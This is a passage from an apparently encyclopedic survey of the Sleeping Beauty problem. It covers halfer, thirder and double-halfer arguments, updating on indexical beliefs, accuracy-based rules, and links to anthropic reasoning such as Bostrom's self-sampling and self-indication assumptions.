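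So Beauty should be a halfer on Monday and a thirder on Tuesday, although the two wakings feel the same. Hawley thinks she should be certain on both days that it is Monday. Russell is undecided about whether Beauty's knowledge of the experiment destroys her ability to remember on Monday what day it was yesterday. Lewis ruled out her remembering this by stipulating that her total evidence is the same at both wakings, and under that stipulation Russell's argument for 1/2 fails.

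### What halfers would have to assume

A short calculation, independent of the published exchange, shows what a halfer who accepts the rule must say about the preliminary probabilities. After Beauty has removed H2, the probability of heads is:

P(heads) = P_pre(H1) / (P_pre(H1) + P_pre(T1) + P_pre(T2))

This equals 1/2 only if P_pre(H1) = P_pre(T1) + P_pre(T2). Since all four preliminary probabilities add up to 1, each side of that equation must equal half of what H2 leaves over. The preliminary probability of heads, which is P_pre(H1) + P_pre(H2), must then be:

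P_pre(heads) = (1 + P_pre(H2)) / 2

Giving H2 any probability therefore raises the starting probability of heads above 1/2. The table gives three cases in which Beauty ends with a probability of 1/2 for heads and T1 and T2 are equally probable.

| H1 | H2 | T1 | T2 | Heads at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

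In the last row, the coin and the day are independent, and heads has a probability of 2/3 on either day. That would be a strange probability to give a fair coin before considering any rule that connects it with Beauty's sleep. A halfer who insists that heads starts at 1/2 can use only the first row, where H2 starts with a probability of zero, so Beauty has nothing to remove.

Suppose that the preliminary probability of heads is 1/2 and that the preliminary probability of Monday, given heads, is m. Then P_pre(H1) is m/2, and removing H2 gives heads a probability of m/(1 + m), which is less than 1/2 for any m below 1. It equals 1/3 only if m is 1/2, so the thirder also has to defend treating Monday and Tuesday as equally likely given heads. If m were 3/5, for example, Beauty's credence in heads would be 3/8.

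A halfer could instead refuse to conditionalize when H2 is ruled out. Ackermans notes that some double halfers use an updating rule that gives all of H2's probability to H1, so that heads stays at 1/2. He objects with a case in which you know that it is June but not which day, and somebody tosses a coin without showing you the result. If the coin lands heads and it is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. Ordinary conditionalization lowers your credence in heads to 1/31, since only one of the thirty heads possibilities remains, along with all thirty tails possibilities. Under the alternative rule, you would have credence 1/2 that it is June 1 and the coin landed heads, which Ackermans calls absurdly high.

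The philosopher Bernhard Salow suggested to Russell a different way of resisting, which keeps both the starting figures of 1/4 and conditionalization. When the woman reads the third card, she learns that H2 is false, but she may also learn that the researchers had adopted a rule that guarantees it. This extra information could be evidence about how the coin landed.

Some invented figures show how this might work. Suppose that each cell starts at 1/4, and that the probability that the researchers adopted the rule is 0.4 given H1, 0 given H2, and 0.2 given either T1 or T2. Averaged over the two days, that probability is 0.2 given heads and 0.2 given tails, which seems right if the researchers chose the rule before the toss. Conditionalizing on the rule's adoption gives H1 a probability of 1/2 and the two tails cells 1/4 each, as Lewis said.

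But these figures make the rule twice as probable in H1 as in T1. Somebody who already knew that it was Monday would have to raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 on learning what the researchers planned to do on Tuesday. Most critics of Lewis find this consequence hard to accept. A thirder will say that the rule should be equally probable in H1, T1 and T2, because Beauty would be awake in all three whether or not the researchers had adopted it. Russell thinks that probabilities with the structure Salow describes are not well motivated, but he considers the idea interesting for halfers to pursue.

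## Later arguments and the link to anthropic reasoning, 2012 to 2026

Horgan and Mahtani's rule is meant to let Beauty update on information that includes beliefs about today. In 2012 Pust argued that nobody can conditionalize on a newly acquired belief that is essentially indexical. Conditionalizing requires a previous credence in that belief, and according to Pust there was none. In *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation*, Pust says that this follows from all three main views about such beliefs. On each view, a person cannot grasp at five past twelve the thought that she expressed at noon with "it is raining now".

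This is a more serious problem than Beauty's having a Sunday credence of 0 in "today is Monday", because on Pust's view she has no Sunday credence at all in what she will think on Monday. The claim also affects more than the argument for 1/3, since Elga and Lewis agree that Beauty should conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday. If she cannot conditionalize, double halfers no longer have to explain why her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Ackermans lists Pust as a double halfer.

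In 2024 Ackermans replied that "today" can refer to a whole day instead of an instant. "Today is Monday", thought at 12:00 and again at 12:05, is then the same belief. Someone who was unsure of it at 12:00 and learns it at 12:05 can conditionalize as usual, as long as she knows that the day has not changed. Ackermans also answers those who insist that each such thought lasts only an instant. Suppose a shop closes only on Mondays and you have no idea what day it is, so at noon your credence that it is open today is 6/7. At 12:05 you learn that it is Monday or Tuesday. You can work out that your credence would have been 1/2 if you had learned this at noon, and adopt that credence now, since nothing relevant has changed in five minutes.

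Pust's later paper raises a further problem for bracketing in general. He argues that an ideally rational person is always certain of her own present credences. If she knows E, she is certain that she is certain of it, and if she is unsure of E, she is certain that she is unsure. So no such person could know exactly what another one knows minus E. But Horgan and Mahtani's rule uses probabilities relative to exactly what is left when E is removed. If every probability must be some possible person's rational credence, the office worker cannot bracket the missing car any more than Beauty can bracket being awake. Pust is inclined to accept the general result and give up the standard account of evidence, on which E supports a hypothesis if adding E to the rest of one's knowledge makes it more probable. A thirder can reply that keeping this requirement on probabilities does not justify giving up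 that account.

### Milano's model

Ackermans's reply covers updating within a single day, but Beauty's last credences before she wakes are from Sunday. Milano argues that she can still start from Sunday. Someone packing for Vienna can consider how probable "it is chilly" is, supposing that today is the day of the visit, even though she knows it isn't. Beauty can likewise consider on Sunday how probable each of the four cells is, supposing that today is Monday or Tuesday. The usual formula leaves these conditional probabilities undefined, so Milano makes them part of Beauty's starting point.

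Her model gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. The probability that it is Monday is α given heads and β given tails, and both numbers are adjustable. When Beauty learns that she wakes up today, the probability of heads becomes α/(1 + α). If she then learns that it is Monday, it becomes α/(α + β).

| | α | β | Heads on waking | Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
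| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Milano prefers the first row, since Beauty initially has no reason to think either day more likely than the other. The third row makes Beauty certain that it is Monday, which conflicts with the assumption that she doesn't know the day. In the second row, α is 1 and the only Tuesday possibility is T2, so Beauty is certain to wake up if it is Tuesday. The rules of the experiment suggest that this probability should be 1/2, the chance of tails.

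A halfer may say that Beauty should assign H2 no probability because she could never discover that she was in it. Milano answers that someone buying travel insurance assigns some probability to dying in a plane crash, although she could never learn that she had died.

The thirder's setting gives each cell a probability of 1/4, as Horgan did. But Milano notes that Horgan's preliminary probabilities are distinct from priors, whereas hers are priors that Beauty updates by ordinary conditionalization. She concludes that halfers and thirders disagree about which priors to choose, a familiar problem for Bayesians. This does not by itself answer Pust, because if Beauty cannot grasp Monday's thoughts on Sunday, she cannot give them conditional probabilities either.

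### Beauty's lucid dreams

Ackermans gives Beauty actual credences to update from. In his version of the story, she has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday, before the time at which the researchers may wake her. She knows that she is dreaming, remembers the experiment and reasons as well as she does when awake. The drug erases her memory of Monday however the coin lands, so the two dreams feel the same. His argument, in the version of June 2026, has four steps:

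1. While dreaming, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads. She will have the dream whichever way the coin lands, so she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday.
2. For all she knows, it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. H2 therefore has a credence above 0, and H1 has a credence below 1/2.
3. The researchers wake her, which rules out H2. She conditionalizes, and her new credence in heads is Cr(H1) / (Cr(H1) + 1/2), where Cr(H1) is her credence in H1 during the dream.
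4. Since Cr(H1) is below 1/2, the result is below 1/2 too.

To reach exactly 1/3, Ackermans adds that the dreaming Beauty should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, and that the day and the coin are independent. Her credence in H1 is then 1/4, and (1/4) / (3/4) is 1/3.

The first four steps use only principles that Lewis accepted, and Pust's objections do not apply to them. While dreaming, Beauty is conscious but does not know whether the researchers will wake her, so her uncertainty requires no bracketing. Her dream and her waking also fall on the same day.

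A halfer could object that Beauty can learn that H2 is false, by waking, but can never learn that it is true. Bradley had used this asymmetry against Dorr's version, in which Beauty wakes on both days and may then discover that she is in H2. Ackermans's version preserves the asymmetry, because after heads Beauty sleeps through the rest of Tuesday. If the halfer says that Beauty should therefore not conditionalize at all, she can reach 1/2 only by transferring all of H2's probability to H1, and the June example counts against that rule.

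The halfer's remaining option is to say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who does not. Ackermans replies that once both are awake, they have the same evidence about the coin. Remembering a dream would be relevant if the researchers caused dreams only after heads, but here Beauty dreams however the coin lands. Anyone who holds that the same relevant evidence permits the same credences must therefore permit both Beauties the same credences about the coin. A halfer who rejects that principle must explain why the dream makes a difference, especially since a Beauty who slept without dreaming can work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed.

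That last point revives part of the dispute about Horgan's argument, because a Beauty who did not dream never held the credences of 1/4. The dream makes those credences easier to accept as rational, but it cannot show that she should update from them unless evidence alone determines what she may believe.

Horgan (2019), in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, also defends an argument for 1/3 that does not begin from preliminary probabilities. It draws on the work of a group led by philosopher John Pollock. Direct inference means deriving the probability of a single case from statistics about cases of its kind. Roughly, if a third of the wakings in such experiments follow heads, Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. But half of all fair tosses land heads, so the argument needs a reason to use 1/3 instead of 1/2. Reichenbach's principle favours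 the figure based on the more specific description. Critics questioned whether the principle applies here, since "is a toss" describes one thing, while a description that links a toss to a waking involves two. Horgan proposes a definition that allows one description to be logically stronger than another even if they concern different numbers of things. He also refines the principle to meet a second objection.

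### Schwarz's argument from accuracy

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, and he calls Horgan's 2004 paper the canonical statement of the argument. Earlier, he had conceded only that the figure may be 1/3 in some versions of the story. He still thinks her credence should be 1/2, because a person's earlier beliefs matter as well as her present evidence. He thinks someone who may lose information should try to limit the damage, and he asks which way of changing her beliefs would serve Beauty best from her point of view on Sunday.

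Schwarz measures this by expected accuracy, where credences are more accurate the closer they are to the truth. With the kind of score he uses, the best credences match the weights assigned to the possibilities. For someone who remembers everything and always knows the time, this method yields ordinary conditionalization.

If Beauty considered only Monday, she would do best to wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. That is Hawley's position. But after tails she will have the same credences again on Tuesday, when her certainty will be badly wrong. Schwarz therefore counts both wakings. He gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each and divides the tails half equally between T1 and T2, so H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each, as in Lewis's view. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3.

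If Schwarz added the scores of the two tails wakings instead of averaging them, all three cells would have equal weight, and Beauty's best credence in heads would be 1/3. So his argument needs a reason to average. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller, destroys him and recreates him on a moon. If a coin lands tails, the machine also makes a second copy on another moon. Under the adding rule, each copy should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although nothing unexpected has happened. The same rule would make people ever more confident of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, just because that interpretation implies that they keep splitting. Schwarz thinks this is wrong. His objection to the adding rule is serious, but a thirder who relies on evidence does not need that rule.

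Schwarz also disputes the claim that no combination of bets can guarantee a thirder a loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On waking, she can say "deal", which costs her $9 if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, she gains $6 in total, but only if she says "deal" at both wakings. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. By that standard, a thirder should say "deal" if she is at least 3/4 confident, given tails, that she says it at the other waking. She then loses $1 however the coin lands. On tails, she counts the same $6 as a result of her choice at each waking, so the example may reveal more about coordinating two choices than about her credence in heads. Schwarz admits that similar bets can exploit halfers.

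Ackermans objects that Schwarz's result depends on when the researchers give the drug. In Schwarz's version, they erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version, they erase it either way, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday with Sunday as her last memory. Her credences on that Wednesday also come directly from her Sunday plan, so the averaging rule splits the 1/2 for heads equally between Monday and Wednesday. H1 then has a weight of 1/4, the same as T1 and T2, which makes her credence in heads 1/3. In Elga's version, the drug also erases her memory of waking on Tuesday, and her credence in heads is 3/7. Yet what Beauty remembers on Wednesday should not affect what she believes on Monday.

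In a more extreme case, Beauty wakes on a million days after tails and immediately learns the date on every day except the first two. Averaging spreads the tails half over all million wakings, so on the first day she should be 99.9998% confident of heads. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all three versions, but 1/3 if she has lucid dreams. He considers this the best defence of Lewis's view because it explains why the dreaming Beauty might be a different case.

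He then asks why she should ignore how accurate she will be a few minutes later, when the researchers tell her that it is Monday. If she gives those later credences equal weight, using a standard accuracy score, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. Schwarz cannot easily dismiss the question. He counts only the beliefs that come directly from the Sunday update, but he is inclined to think that a full theory would cover the whole future course of a person's beliefs. Ackermans concedes that his dream argument fails in Schwarz's version. If nobody erases her memory of Monday after heads, a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday would remember waking the day before, so a dream without such a memory already rules out H2.

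### Observers and wakings

Beauty's problem resembles questions in anthropic reasoning, which asks what a person can infer from the fact that she exists or from the position in which she finds herself. Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* discusses two assumptions that lead to different answers:

- The self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count as relevantly like you.
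- The self-indication assumption: other things equal, favour hypotheses on which there are more observers in your position.

Beauty is one person however the coin lands, so applying these assumptions to her means counting wakings instead of people. With self-indication, tails counts double because it contains two wakings like hers, so her credence in heads is 1/3. With self-sampling alone, and a reference class of only the wakings in the experiment, every possible waking belongs to the class, so finding herself in one is no evidence about the coin and her credence stays at 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence rises to 2/3, as Lewis said.

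The self-sampling answer depends on the reference class. Suppose the class also contains n other waking moments, which occur however the coin lands. A random member is then one of the experiment's wakings with probability 1/(n + 1) after heads and 2/(n + 2) after tails, so Beauty's credence in heads should be (n + 2)/(3n + 4). This is 1/2 when n is 0 and approaches 1/3 as n grows. When n is 1, it is 3/7, which Schwarz's averaging also gives in Elga's version, where the extra moment is Wednesday's waking. Averaging over future wakings uses the same arithmetic as sampling from them at random, so Schwarz's rule has the same difficulty about which moments to include.

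Larger numbers make both standard answers look extreme. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and on 1,000 successive days after tails. An extension of Horgan's method starts with 1,000 heads cells and 1,000 tails cells of equal probability. Being awake rules out 999 of the heads cells, which leaves heads with a probability of 1/1001. A Lewisian halfer keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, but she must raise it to 1000/1001 on learning that it is the first day, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom rejects both positions and proposes his hybrid model.

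Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, equally supported by their evidence. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more probable, given that we exist. Most people think the philosopher cannot know this without the experiment, but the philosopher's calculation has the same form as the one that gives Beauty 1/1001.

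A thirder can accept 1/1001 and still disagree with the philosopher. To get the philosopher's answer by Horgan's method, one must start with equally many places for observers under each theory, treat most of the places under the first theory as empty, and then rule those out because one exists. That requires a reason to regard an empty place as a situation one might have been in. Beauty has such a reason for H2, because she still exists on Tuesday after heads, though she is asleep. Schwarz draws this distinction when he compares her with the traveller, who has no second copy after heads. He suggests that the evidence of a traveller who wakes on the first moon arguably supports heads to degree 1/2.

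The distinction also matters for a case of Bostrom's that Ackermans discusses. The real Beauty wakes on Monday, and if the coin lands tails, the researchers later create and wake a million duplicates who share her memories. If she treats all these positions alike, her credence in heads on waking should be about one in a million, which Bostrom finds hard to believe. Ackermans replies that one might apply indifference to what day it is but not to who one is. He also changes the story so that the duplicates exist from Sunday night and have lucid dreams, but the researchers wake them only after tails. A dreaming Beauty would then be nearly certain that she was a duplicate, and if woken she should be nearly certain of tails. That seems reasonable, but only because the duplicates exist however the coin lands. It doesn't support the philosopher, whose extra observers exist under only one of the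 two theories.
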